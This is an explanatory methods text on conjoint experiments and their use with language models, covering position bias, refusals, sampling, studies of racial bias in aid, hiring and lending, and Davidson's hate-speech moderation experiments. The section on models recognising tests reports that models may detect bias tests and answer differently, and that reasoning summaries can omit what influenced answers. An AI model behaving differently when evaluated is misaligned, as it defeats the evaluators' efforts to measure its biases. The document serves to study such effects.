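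Marginal means don't solve the other problems with averages. In the five-voter example, the marginal mean is 0.475 for veterans and 0.525 for other candidates, although most of the voters favour veterans. Marginal means also change with the profile distribution. When the proportion of posts with slurs falls from 50 to 10 percent, the share of those posts that the respondent flags rises from 0.75 to 0.95. If two groups of respondents see different mixes of profiles, their marginal means can differ even if their preferences are identical.

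### Attention and salience

So far, the examples have assumed that people keep the same preferences whichever attributes the researcher displays. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* gives up this assumption. In its model, a person's utility from a profile is

V = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₖuₖ

where uₖ is how much she likes the level of attribute k and αₖ is how much weight she gives the attribute. The weights add up to one. In an experiment, she divides them among only the attributes on the screen.

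Suppose that in real elections a voter gives gender a weight of 0.1, age 0.1, and everything else 0.8. If an experiment shows only gender and age, and she keeps their relative importance the same, each gets a weight of 0.5. The effect of gender on her utility is then five times as large as in a real election. In general, the model predicts that the effect in the experiment equals the real-world effect divided by the total real-world weight of the displayed attributes.

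The evidence fits the prediction that effects shrink as researchers add attributes. Researchers who compared 67 experiments about candidates found that the effect of gender was smaller when the profiles had more attributes. They then ran their own experiment, in which 1,200 Americans saw profiles with 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 attributes, and the effect again generally shrank as the number rose. But each attribute also decides fewer choices when more attributes vary, even for the attentive respondent who flags posts, so the pattern doesn't show that displaying an attribute makes people care about it more.

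The model also includes *salience*, the extent to which an attribute stands out in a particular comparison. An attribute is more salient when the two profiles' levels are further from their average, relative to that average. For candidates aged 40 and 75, the average is 57.5 and each age is about 30 percent away from it. For candidates aged 40 and 52, the distance is 13 percent. Less salient attributes receive less weight. If age and education would normally count equally, and the less salient one loses half its weight, the weights become 2/3 and 1/3.

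Changing a candidate's age can then change how much her education counts, so the measured effect of age includes that change too. This can reverse the sign of an effect. In the experiment with 1,200 Americans, the estimated effect of gender was 0.15 with two attributes and −0.08 with eight. In a second experiment, the researchers let the two candidates differ only by neighbouring levels, such as ages 52 and 60, so that no difference would stand out much. The effect of gender was then positive for every number of attributes.

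This supports the model only weakly. The second experiment had different respondents and took place two months later, so something other than the restriction on levels may have caused the difference. Its estimates were also higher with ten attributes (0.27) than with four (0.10), contrary to the prediction that effects shrink as attributes are added. The researchers also reanalysed the hotel experiment described earlier and found that the signs of minor effects, such as the pillow's, changed with the number of attributes. Few of those estimates were statistically significant, and estimates of effects near zero often change sign by chance. The effects of the view and the internet connection were stable.

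According to PoliSciData, an eye-tracking study by Jenke and colleagues (2021) found that people faced with more information concentrate on the attributes that matter to them and ignore the rest, which suggests that AMCEs do reflect importance. This fits the stable effects in the hotel experiment, but it doesn't rule out larger distortions for attributes of moderate importance.

The model implies that an experiment should show the facts that people would consider in the real decision. *Generalization Issues in Conjoint Experiment* suggests that the Swiss citizenship study matched the referendums so well partly because its respondents saw much the same facts as the voters had. The paper recommends finding out beforehand which attributes people use and leaving out irrelevant ones, since a surprising detail may attract attention that it would never get outside the experiment.

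### Differences between individual respondents

An AMCE near zero can mean that nobody cares about an attribute or that people's opposite preferences cancel out. Comparing groups reveals such a split only if the researcher has measured the characteristic that divides people.

One alternative is to estimate the effects separately for each respondent, as Zhirkov proposes in work summarised in PoliSciData's *How to Recover Individual Preferences From Conjoint Experiments*. But each person completes only a few tasks, so these estimates are imprecise. For an attribute with two equally likely levels, the standard error of one person's effect is roughly √(1/(2K)), where K is the number of tasks. That is 0.22 with ten tasks and 0.13 with 30, so ten tasks are too few to reliably distinguish an effect of 0.25 from zero.

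Together, the individual estimates can still show whether the effect differs between respondents. If veteran status affected no one's choices, estimates based on ten tasks would have a standard deviation of about 0.22 across respondents. If half the respondents insisted on veterans and half rejected them, the average would still be zero, but the estimates would cluster around +0.50 and −0.50. In a less extreme case, a researcher could detect the split without being able to say much about most individuals.

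Other methods combine information from similar respondents. *Item Response Theory for Conjoint Survey Experiments* (Caughey, Katsumata and Yamamoto, 2021) adapts a technique from educational testing, where researchers estimate pupils' abilities and the difficulty of the questions from the same answers. In a conjoint experiment, researchers can use respondents' choices to place them on a hidden scale, such as left to right, and estimate how each attribute's appeal changes along it. This can also show which attributes appeal to the same people.

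The cluster model mentioned earlier instead sorts respondents into a few types, each with its own weights. It suits the five voters in the example, who belong to two types, but a scale works better when preferences vary gradually across respondents. Both approaches require assumptions about how people choose that the AMCE does not. A researcher can test these assumptions by fitting the model to some of each respondent's tasks and checking how well it predicts the respondent's answers to the rest.

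## What changes when the respondent is a language model

A person who completes 30 tasks gives too few answers for a precise estimate of her individual preferences. A language model can complete 10,000, which reduces the standard error of a two-level attribute's effect to about 0.007. Random error then matters less than how the model produces its answers and what a sample of them represents.

### From prompt to answer

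The researcher writes a prompt with a gap for each attribute, and a program fills the gaps with randomly drawn levels. The prompt also contains the question and the required answer format, such as a single number.

The model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. It computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token, and then draws one with probability

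Pr(i) = e^(uᵢ/τ) / Σ e^(uⱼ/τ), summed over all tokens j

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ is the *temperature*, a setting that controls randomness. Near a temperature of 0, the token with the highest logit always wins. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this rule is a conditional logit, with the logits as utilities and the temperature as the size of the random error. If the answer is a single token, such as A or B, the assumption about random error therefore holds by construction. Whether the attributes' weights simply add up is still an open question for each model.

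Lowering the temperature inflates all the estimated weights. *Whose hotel does the AI recommend?* (2026) uses AMCEs as its main measure because raw logit coefficients from different models or temperatures are not comparable.

A program then extracts the answer from the model's text. *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026) asked 14 models to judge requests for charitable aid, and asked again once if the program couldn't read the answer. No model refused, and the program could read 99.96 percent of the ratings and 96.7 percent of the rankings. Other experiments lose more answers. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (Weeber, Hinz and colleagues, 2026) got many invalid answers from base models, which are trained only to continue text. Some instruction-tuned models, which are trained further to follow requests, refused to make hiring decisions.

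Dropping refusals can bias an AMCE, because randomisation balances the attributes across all tasks but not necessarily across those the model answers. Suppose a model follows the same rule as the imaginary respondent who flags posts, but refuses whenever both posts contain a slur. In the remaining tasks, every post with a slur is paired with a clean one, so the model flags 100 percent of them instead of 75 percent. It still flags 25 percent of clean posts, so the slur's estimated AMCE rises from 0.50 to 0.75. Researchers should check whether refusals depend on the attributes.

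Researchers can also offer a neutral option. *Mind the Gap* (2026) lets models answer "Equal" or "Depends" and reports how often they do so separately from their choices. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), models that could abstain but still made a choice showed much the same preferences as in a forced choice. Frequent abstention is thus poor evidence that a model is unbiased. Abstention can also depend on the layout. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) found that moving the "unknown" option switched 7.8 percent of items between an answer and an abstention.

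### Carryover and stability

Researchers can give the model each task in a new conversation. The model then has no record of earlier profiles, so they can't influence its answer, which no survey of people can guarantee.

Researchers lose this advantage if they put all the tasks into one conversation. Kang (2026), in *Auditing Question-Order Effects in Large Language Models with the QQ Equality*, asked a small open model pairs of yes-or-no questions and kept the first answer in the conversation. For some pairs, changing the order of the questions reversed the answers. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, warns that chat websites may carry memories from one conversation to the next, and that some research software returns a stored reply when it receives the same prompt again.

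A model doesn't get tired, but its provider may change it without notice under the same name. Lin therefore advises researchers to record the exact version and the date. Running the tasks in random order also helps, because a change partway through will then affect all attribute levels about equally.

### Position preference

Starting a new conversation does not remove the effect of profile order within a prompt. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) asked models to pick one of four meaningless labels, such as ZK or RV, and varied the order. Grok 3 picked the first label all 50 times. A version of Cohere's Command picked RV in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared. Across 711 combinations of model, task and labels, the first option was chosen unusually often in 266 and unusually rarely in 211. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) also found that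 some models were less likely to choose a product when it was listed first. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that most models favoured candidates near the start of long lists, even when the numbering ran backwards. Researchers therefore need to randomise the order and the labels separately.

Suppose a model takes the first profile in 30 percent of tasks regardless of content and otherwise judges the content. Let p be the probability that it prefers profile x to profile z when it judges the content. It then chooses x with probability 0.3 + 0.7p if x comes first and 0.7p if x comes second. With random order, the average is

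0.15 + 0.7p

An AMCE is the difference in this probability between two levels, so the 0.15 cancels and every AMCE is multiplied by 0.7. If the model otherwise flags posts as the imaginary respondent does, the slur's AMCE falls from 0.50 to 0.35 and that of negative replies from 0.25 to 0.175. The effects keep their relative sizes, and the habit can be detected from the share of first-listed posts that the model flags, which is 65 percent.

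The result is worse if the order of the posts depends on their content. Suppose the program always lists a post with a slur before one without, and slurs have no effect on which post the model flags. When only one post has a slur, the model flags it 65 percent of the time because it comes first. When both posts or neither have one, each gets half the flags. The slur's estimated AMCE is then 0.15 instead of zero.

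With a model, researchers can balance position exactly by showing every pair in both orders and averaging the answers. Averaging doesn't undo the shrinkage, and the correction for random error that Clayton and colleagues developed for people can overshoot. For example, if a model at temperature 0 picks whichever profile comes first in a fixed 30 percent of pairs, it chooses the same profile in both orders in the other 70 percent. The correct factor is 0.7, but their formula gives √(2 × 0.7 − 1) = 0.63 because it assumes that errors in the two answers are independent.

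A fixed 30 percent rule is probably too simple. Buchanan and Foster asked 12 models to choose between financial assets and found that they reliably rejected an asset that was worse in every respect. The order of the options affected choices mainly when the assets were about equally attractive. This pattern fits a model in which being first adds a fixed bonus to a profile's utility. The table compares the two mechanisms, with the bonus set so that both give the same result when the profiles are equally good.

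| Preference for x without position effects | 30 percent rule: x first, x second | Fixed bonus: x first, x second |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 65%, 35% | 65%, 35% |
| 95% | 96.5%, 66.5% | 97%, 91% |

A fixed bonus for the first profile can hide a model's weak preferences, though strong ones mostly still show. At temperature 0, the model picks the first profile whenever the second profile's advantage is smaller than the bonus. A minor attribute can then have an AMCE near zero even though the model favours one of its levels.

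### What the sample is

In conjoint experiments with people, researchers cluster standard errors by respondent. With one model there is only one cluster, so the factor G/(G − 1) in the usual formula, where G is the number of clusters, divides by zero. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) explains that answers from separate conversations may be independent draws from one model's distribution of outputs, but they are not independent in the way different people's answers are. Lin's term for treating them as separate participants is pseudoreplication.

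Estimates can vary with the random sampling of tokens, the stimuli, the wording of the prompt and the choice of model. The claim being made determines which of these sources of variation a standard error should cover.

| Source of variation | How to measure it | When the standard error should cover it |
|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Repeat the same prompt | Always |
| Stimuli | Use many profiles or texts | When the claim extends beyond the exact texts used |
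| Prompt wording | Paraphrase the instructions | When the claim extends beyond one prompt |
| Choice of model | Test other models | When the claim is about models in general |

Repeating prompts reduces only the first kind of variation. If a researcher asks about n pairs m times each, the variance of the average answer is roughly

σ²(pairs)/n + σ²(sampling)/(nm)

and a larger m shrinks only the second term. Weeber and colleagues, for example, sampled 200 answers for each description of a job applicant and clustered the standard errors by description. Their 192 descriptions gave 38,400 answers for each direction of the rating scale. The usual adjustment, which *GYROval* (2026) applies to tests of language models, divides the number of answers by 1 + ρ(m − 1), where ρ is the correlation between answers to the same description. If ρ were 0.5, the 38,400 answers would be worth about 380 independent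 ones. New pairs are therefore usually a better use of money than more answers to old ones.

A language model's answers often show almost no sampling variation. In Kang's main test, the model put nearly all the probability on one answer for 17 of 18 question pairs. Such probabilities can't stand in for the spread of opinion in a population. Lin notes that answers can still vary at temperature 0, because rounding in the provider's calculations can differ between requests.

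To measure how presentation affects a model's answers, researchers need to know how often the answers change when the same prompt is repeated. Satla and Nagaraj gave GPT-4o 50 reasoning questions, then asked them again with the answer options relabelled. It got 39 right each time, but 11 answers changed, five of them from right to wrong. Repeating the original prompt changed only four answers.

Differences between models can be larger still. When Hung and colleagues reran published conjoint experiments on five models, the estimates often differed between models by more than sampling error would explain, while changing the temperature made little difference. Five models are too few to estimate how much models in general vary. According to *GYROval*, clustering by model is reliable only with around 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 models, tests designed to give 5 percent false positives give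 8 to 12 percent. Models from the same company may also share training data and methods. Reporting each model separately, with a standard error that accounts for variation across stimuli, is usually more informative.

### Lukk's study of charitable aid

Earlier studies disagreed, sometimes about the same model, on whether language models favour or penalise women and ethnic minorities. Lukk suspected that the form of the question caused the disagreement, and tested this by writing 75 appeals for help with medical bills, rent or education and pairing them with names suggesting one of four racial groups and one of two genders. The models rated single appeals from one to five, ranked several side by side, and divided $10,000 among the claimants. Some comparisons were *transparent*, with appeals that were identical except for the names, and others were *disguised*, with a different story for each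 name.

In the ratings, Black claimants scored 0.09 points higher than White claimants, Hispanic claimants 0.06 higher and Asian claimants 0.05 higher. In the rankings, Asian claimants placed 0.067 positions behind White claimants (95 percent interval 0.017 to 0.116). Hispanic claimants placed 0.044 behind, with an interval that just included zero, and Black claimants showed no detectable difference. The clearest reversal was for Asian claimants, but their ranking penalty was small, equivalent to losing one place in every 15 rankings.

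When dividing money, the median model gave everyone the same amount in every transparent comparison by race, but in only 2 percent of the disguised ones. The average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Part of this increase may be noise, because Lukk averaged the gaps ignoring their direction, so the random variation added by different stories can't cancel out. The reason for needing help mattered far more than race. Claimants whose need had an outside cause received $469 more than those whose own choices had caused it.

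### Vohra and Ravikiran's test in other domains

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether Lukk's reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models (Kimi K3, Qwen3.5-397B, Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). For each domain, they combined 12 existing profiles, such as résumés or credit files, with the 40 names from Lukk's study. The models rated each application from one to five, decided yes or no, and ranked groups of four. Unlike Lukk, they told the models that ties were allowed.

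The ranking tasks came in four versions. In two, the four applications differed only in their racially distinctive names or in an irrelevant detail such as a hobby. In the other two, the applications also differed in quality, as in a conjoint experiment, and the names suggested either different racial groups or, as a placebo, the same one.

The study's main test, chosen before data collection, was whether the gap between Black and White job applicants differed between ratings and rankings. The estimated difference was 0.01 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.17. The study also included 36 planned contrasts, which compared three racial groups with White applicants and women with men in each domain and format. None remained significant after a correction that limits the expected share of false positives among significant results.

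The data are still compatible with a small advantage in ratings for Black applicants. Their ratings were 0.047 points higher in hiring (0.002 to 0.092) and 0.045 points higher in lending (0.016 to 0.074), about half of Lukk's 0.09. The interval for lending implies a p-value of about 0.002, which would be significant in a single test but falls just short after correction for 36 tests. In triage the difference was only 0.003 points. In the yes-or-no hiring decisions, the models shortlisted 56 percent of applications, and the gap between Black and White applicants was 0.2 percentage points.

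The rankings gave less precise estimates. In hiring, the interval for the gap between Black and White applicants ran from −0.15 to 0.20 positions, wide enough to contain Lukk's 0.067. After seeing this result, Vohra and Ravikiran collected more rankings, four times as many as in the original set, and ran an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects above a given size. The combined data ruled out a penalty of 0.052 positions or more. In lending and triage, the study could reliably detect only penalties of at least 0.13 and 0.23 positions, respectively.

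Lukk found the ranking penalty for Asian claimants but not for Black ones, whereas the main test and the extra analysis in the hiring study both concern Black applicants. For Asian job applicants, the interval for the difference between ratings and rankings runs from −0.29 to 0.24 standard deviations, so a reversal of the size Lukk reported remains possible.

To check that their analysis could find a disparity, Vohra and Ravikiran planted known ones in the triage rankings.

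| Planted disparity | Recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.03 | −0.12 to 0.17 |
| 0.10 | 0.08 | −0.07 to 0.22 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.14 to 0.25 |
| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The analysis recovered the large disparities but couldn't distinguish small ones from zero, and the disparities in dispute are small. The study also didn't measure whether the models associated the names with race. When Vohra and Ravikiran reran Lukk's own appeals on their five models, both effects were in the same direction as before, but both intervals included zero.

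Listing order had a clearer effect than race. Being listed first improved an applicant's rank by 0.11 positions (0.03 to 0.18), or 0.094 standard deviations. The largest demographic effect on rankings was 0.049 standard deviations, but the difference between these two effects could be due to chance.

Randomisation can easily fail in a script. In one follow-up test, the program paired Black names with weaker applications, which averaged 2.96 under the original wording, compared with 3.39 for those with White names. With one set of reworded instructions, Black applicants appeared to score 0.32 points lower than White ones, but when the researchers compared ratings of the same applications, the rewording changed the racial gap by only 0.01.

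The results cover only 12 profiles per domain, and the intervals don't include variation between repeated runs. Four of the models answered without generating reasoning first. When two models did reason first, Black applicants' advantage in the hiring ratings fell from 0.075 points to 0.009.

### When models recognise the test

Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked all four candidates equally whenever the applications differed only in the names. Lukk's models had split the money equally in the same situation, and Lukk suggested that the models might have recognised a test of bias. They may also have treated the claimants equally because nothing relevant distinguished them. The models also tied all the applications in the version with hobbies, which fits this simpler explanation.

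However, the models may have taken the hobby comparisons for bias tests too. In new conversations, Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model a request it had received and asked what the request was for. In their own words, the models described 89 percent of the transparent comparisons and 89 percent of the hobby comparisons as tests of fairness or bias. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of recognizing a test from a reasonable response to identical applications.

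The answers also depended on how the researchers asked. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of five options, the models picked it for 70 percent of the disguised comparisons, but also for 74 percent of the placebo ones, which had no racial contrast. Unprompted, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2 percent of the disguised comparisons and 5 percent of the placebo ones. Varying the applications seems to hide the purpose fairly well, although the unprompted figures come from an unvalidated keyword search.

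Varying many attributes may not prevent polite answers if the text names a sensitive group. Weeber and colleagues gave people and 11 models the same descriptions of prospective tenants. On a five-point scale, people's willingness to invite applicants to a viewing was about 0.2 points lower for transgender applicants than for men who were not transgender. Four of the six instruction-tuned models rated transgender women 0.05 to 0.15 points higher than those men. The same models showed stereotypes in a separate question-answering test, so Weeber and colleagues suspect that words such as "trans" trigger polite behaviour learned in training. They didn't test this directly, and one base model without such training also favoured transgender women, by 0.17 points.

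### Forcing a choice between equal options

Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties because a model forced to rank identical applications can only answer arbitrarily, and position is then the only systematic influence. Lukk did not offer ties, but some models gave them anyway, in 6.8 percent of the transparent comparisons by race.

The evidence counts against Vohra and Ravikiran's suggestion that this difference between the studies may explain part of Lukk's reversal. The penalty for Asian claimants was larger in Lukk's disguised comparisons (0.075 positions), where the models almost never tried to tie the appeals, than in the transparent ones (0.050). Counting the invalid ties as equal ranks also left Lukk's estimates almost unchanged.

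Forced choices between equal options can still mislead in other designs. The imaginary respondent tosses a coin when two posts match, but a model at temperature 0 picks the answer with the higher logit, which will usually be the same one every time. If the model favours the first option and the White applicant always comes first, it will choose the White applicant in every task. Randomising the order means each applicant is chosen 50 percent of the time, so the AMCE is correctly zero.

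Randomising the order doesn't help if the name itself affects the choice. Suppose two applicants are otherwise identical, one applicant's name raises their logit by 0.01, and position has no effect. The model chooses that applicant 50.25 percent of the time at temperature 1 and every time at temperature 0, even though a small difference in qualifications would outweigh the name. If the applicants also differed in experience and education, the name's AMCE would be close to zero.

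## How people and models weigh the features of posts in content moderation

Platforms increasingly leave decisions about harmful posts to software. Conjoint experiments can show which features of a post make people want it removed and whether a model responds to the same features.

### What people want removed

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 Americans what they would do about people who spread misinformation. The cases varied in seven attributes: who the person was, their party, their number of followers, the topic, whether the claims were completely false or only misleading, whether this was a first or a repeated offence, and what harm followed. Each respondent judged 16 cases, one at a time, deciding whether to remove the posts and whether to leave the account alone, issue a warning,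 or suspend it temporarily or indefinitely.

Respondents could remove everything or nothing, so the experiment also measured how often they wanted to step in. They removed the posts in 71 percent of cases of Holocaust denial, 69 percent of election denial, 66 percent of antivaccination and 58 percent of climate change denial. The table shows the largest AMCEs, in percentage points.

| Change in the case | Remove the posts | Suspend the account |
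|---|---|---|
| Holocaust denial instead of climate change denial | +13 | +16 |
| Severe harm instead of none | +9 | +19 |
| Repeated instead of first offence | +4 | +17 |

A repeated offence mattered four times as much in decisions about suspending the account as in decisions about removing the posts. The weights people give to features thus depend on the decision, so a study of which posts people would remove may not show which accounts they would suspend.

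The effect of the topic is harder to interpret than the other two, because the harm was worded differently for each topic. Severe harm meant five deaths after a violent demonstration in the election cases, and one person killed in antisemitic attacks in the Holocaust cases. Medium harm in the election cases was a peaceful demonstration. Most respondents did not consider this serious, and it had no effect on their decisions. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect the consequences described rather than the topic. The researchers also told respondents what harm the posts had caused, which a real moderator rarely knows.

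The person posting, their party and their number of followers had little or no effect on average, but the effect of followers varied with respondents' priorities. Kozyreva and colleagues had asked respondents beforehand whether protecting free expression or stopping disinformation mattered more, and 47 percent chose free expression. This group was less likely to remove posts by accounts with more than a million followers than posts by smaller accounts, while the other respondents were more likely to.

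Democrats chose to remove more posts than Republicans on every topic, and Holocaust denial was the only topic on which most Republicans chose removal. The gap remained among respondents whose beliefs were accurate, which suggests that it exists only partly because Republicans more often believed the claims. Only 32 percent of Republicans rejected the statement that the 2020 election was stolen, compared with 84 percent of Democrats. The comparison among accurate respondents is correlational, because beliefs can't be assigned at random. *Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* also found a wide gap for false headlines, with Democrats wanting a headline removed with a probability of 0.69 and Republicans with a probability of 0.34.

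In *Illusory interparty disagreement* (Solomon, Hall and colleagues, 2024), 3,357 Americans read descriptions of hate speech posts that varied in the group they targeted, their severity, and the author's party and position in society. Respondents said which posts they would remove and guessed what other people would remove. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed about what to remove but did not expect to. *Citizen preferences for online hate speech regulation* surveyed people in more than one country and found that some features of a post's content strongly affected how hateful people found it, while its context mattered little.

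These results suggest that people judge posts much more by their content than by who wrote them. Slurs complicate this distinction because a slur's meaning can depend on who uses it.

### Davidson's simulated posts

The sociologist Thomas Davidson designed an experiment to study this problem and ran it with both people and models. *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* (Davidson, 2025) compares which posts people and models flag. A follow-up, *AI reasoning effort mirrors human decision time on content moderation tasks* (Davidson, 2025), compares how much effort the same choices take and describes the design in detail.

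Each post is an image that looks like a screenshot from X, formerly Twitter.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Slur | none, generic insult, sexist, homophobic, racist, reclaimed, anti-White |
| Cursing | absent, present |
| Topic | sports, politics, entertainment, workplace, everyday life |
| Author | Black woman, Black man, White woman, White man, anonymous |
| Reply | none, agrees, disagrees |
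| Likes | 0 to 5, 25 to 50 |

A reclaimed slur is one that members of the targeted group have adopted for their own use. The one used here is the variant spelling of the racist slur, which automated detectors have often mistaken for abuse when Black users write it. The generic insult shows how people react to rudeness not aimed at any social group.

Davidson used GPT-4 to draft ten texts for each topic and edited some of them by hand. The texts are vague enough for any of the terms to fit, so the design needs no forbidden combinations. Each kind of author is represented by ten fictional people, each with a name, a username and a computer-generated face. Combining seven slur conditions, two cursing conditions, 50 texts, 50 authors, three reply conditions and two levels of likes gives 210,000 possible posts.

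Race and gender form a single attribute because randomizing the name and face separately would often pair a man's name with a woman's photograph. Using ten people for each group keeps one unusual face from determining the result. Names and faces may still suggest other traits, such as age or social class.

In mid-2024, 1,854 American adults each saw X's policy on hateful conduct and 15 pairs of posts, and chose the post in each pair that was more likely to violate the policy. Davidson recruited extra Black and LGBT+ respondents because hate speech often targets these groups. The policy forbids attacks based on race, gender, sexual orientation and several other characteristics, but does not mention swearing, likes or the author's identity.

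The experiment was large enough to estimate the effect of the author's race separately for each slur. Respondents saw 55,620 posts, so each term appeared in about 7,900, with roughly 3,200 by Black authors and 3,200 by White authors. The experiment had 80 percent power to detect a difference of about 3.5 percentage points between Black and White authors for a single term, by the approximation used earlier for standard errors.

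### Slurs, authors and prompts

The slur influences these choices far more than any other feature. Davidson ranked the seven conditions by how offensive people found them, from no slur to the racist slur. When two posts were at least three ranks apart, four of the six models in the follow-up chose the one with the more offensive term in at least 98 percent of pairs. People nearly always did the same when the posts were furthest apart in rank.

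Such a strong effect limits how large the effects of the other attributes can be. If a respondent always flagged the post with the more offensive term, the slur would decide six pairs out of seven. Cursing could then matter only in the seventh, and its AMCE could not exceed 0.50 / 7, or about 0.07. The actual limit is somewhat higher because other attributes can also affect the choice when the two terms are similarly offensive. Even so, a small AMCE for cursing or for the author's race would not show that people or models ignore that attribute.

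The average is especially uninformative about race. Suppose that a respondent is 20 percentage points less likely to flag the reclaimed slur when the author is Black rather than White, and that race makes no difference to any other post. The AMCE, averaged over all seven conditions, is then only about 3 points. Researchers therefore need to estimate the effect of the author's race separately for each term.

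In *Auditing multimodal large language models for context-aware content moderation*, Davidson (2024) first ran the experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which can read both text and images. The model responded to context much as people did. In particular, it considered the race of the post's author when deciding whether racist language or a reclaimed slur violated the policy.

The 2025 study added versions of Google's Gemini and several models that anyone can download. The larger, more advanced models made context-sensitive judgements that closely matched people's. But demographic and lexical biases were pervasive, particularly among the smaller models. A lexical bias is a reaction to a word itself, regardless of how the writer uses it.

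Such reactions can vary a great deal between systems. Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes tested seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, as described in the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI platforms are inconsistent detecting hate speech*. They generated every combination instead of drawing a random sample, which is practical when the respondent is a machine. Because the systems' judgements were inconsistent with each other, a platform can't rely on an audit of a model other than the one it uses.

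Davidson also tested whether a model's judgements depend on how it learns who the author is. The replication files for *Multimodal large language models can make context-sensitive hate speech evaluations* include sets of posts without faces and sets without names. When GPT-4o had only a written or only a visual cue, its judgements varied significantly less with context than when it had both. Some of the models in the later study were especially responsive to visual cues. A platform that gives its model only the text of a post may therefore get different decisions from one that gives it a screenshot, even with the same model and policy.

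Additional instructions made GPT-4o more sensitive to context, though some demographic bias persisted. Across the models in the 2025 study, prompting could increase context sensitivity but could not eliminate it. Instructions alone may therefore not be enough for a platform that wants the model to apply the same rule to every author. Removing the name and photograph from the input would be more reliable, but the model would also lose information that could help it recognise a reclaimed slur.

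Because the choice was forced, these results can't show how many posts a model would remove. Six out of seven posts also contain an insult or a slur, a far higher share than on a real platform. With a realistic mix, the minor attributes would decide many more of the choices.

### Decision time and reasoning length

Davidson's follow-up uses the same pairs to compare how hard each choice is for people and models. It measures difficulty by the time until a person's first click and by the number of reasoning tokens a model generates before answering. The first version covered OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4, which were among the best models in mid-2025 and now have newer successors. The November 2026 revision adds three smaller open models: Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Kimi-VL.

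When both posts contained the same slur, or neither contained one, people took 31 percent longer, and the models' reasoning was between 51 percent (Gemini) and 306 percent (Qwen) longer. The next table compares a post without a slur with each kind of post. It shows the time people took and the length of the models' reasoning as multiples of those for the easiest comparison, in which the other post contained a racist slur.

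| Other post contains | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro | o3 | Qwen 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racist slur | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Homophobic slur | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.14 | 1.03 |
| Reclaimed slur | 1.09 | 1.08 | 1.19 | 1.18 |
| Anti-White slur | 1.13 | 0.97 | 1.26 | 1.69 |
| Sexist slur | 1.37 | 1.19 | 2.77 | 4.01 |
| Generic insult | 1.49 | 1.77 | 2.88 | 11.53 |
| No slur | 1.69 | 2.09 | 3.00 | 11.09 |

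Nearly the same comparisons were hard for people and models. A post with the reclaimed slur was almost as easy to tell from a clean post as one with the racist slur, which suggests that sensitivity to context does not make models treat the reclaimed slur like an ordinary word. Telling the reclaimed slur from the racist one was harder. It took people 1.21 times as long as the easiest comparison, and took Qwen 5.7 times as much reasoning.

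For single decisions, the length of a model's reasoning had a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.19 with the time a person took, so it explains less than 4 percent of the variation in that time. When Davidson averaged all pairs with the same combination of slurs, the correlation rose to between 0.85 and 0.93.

Both figures are correct. A person's time on one pair depends on many things besides the posts, such as distraction. The attributes together explain only 6.6 percent of the variation in time, after adjusting for practice and differences between people. Even a perfect measure of their separate effects would correlate with time at only about 0.26. Averaging about 970 decisions for each combination removes most of this noise. Davidson checked that averaging alone didn't produce the high correlations by putting the pairs into random groups of the same size. The correlations for those groups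 stayed between 0.14 and 0.18 on average.

But the high correlations are based on averages for only 28 combinations of slurs. When Davidson also separated the pairs by topic and author, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.41. Each of those groups contained only about six pairs, so the average times were noisy, and even a perfect predictor could have reached only about 0.43. The data therefore can't show much about whether authors' identities make the same choices hard for people and for models.

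In the first version of the paper, Davidson interprets the results as a sign that models, like people, switch from quick rules of thumb to slower deliberation when a choice is hard. But a short program that compared the slurs first, and the other attributes only in a tie, would also take longer on pairs with the same slur, without deliberating in any interesting sense. Similar effort shows that people and models find similar comparisons close, but they could reach their answers in different ways. To find out whether the reasoning causes the answer, researchers would have to change the reasoning or cut it short and see whether the answer changes.

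The reasoning text is not a reliable record of the process either. Davidson and two assistants coded 200 of Gemini's reasoning traces, but these were summaries Google provided instead of the full text, and earlier research has found that models can leave out what influenced them. Researchers can still use the summaries to form hypotheses and test them by experiment. In one summary, Gemini rates a slur against Black people as worse than one against White people, citing the policy's emphasis on protecting historically marginalised groups. A researcher could delete that part of the policy and see whether the ranking changes.

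Davidson suggests that platforms could use long reasoning to identify cases that need a human reviewer. The results give this some support. Depending on the model, the model and the person who had judged the pair chose the same post in 75 to 95 percent of the pairs on which the model reasoned least, but in only 51 to 63 percent of those on which it reasoned most. However, models also reasoned at length when both posts were harmless, because neither was worse. The length of reasoning in this task reflects how close the comparison is rather than how serious the posts are, so the proposal needs testing on posts that a model judges one at a time.

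On pairs with the same slur, the models agreed with people only 49 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. People and models may still have weighed the minor attributes the same way. If a person and a model each had a 60 percent chance of flagging the first post of a pair, they would agree only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52 percent of the time, even though their preferences were identical. Since only one person judged each pair, the data can't separate disagreement between people and models from disagreement among people.

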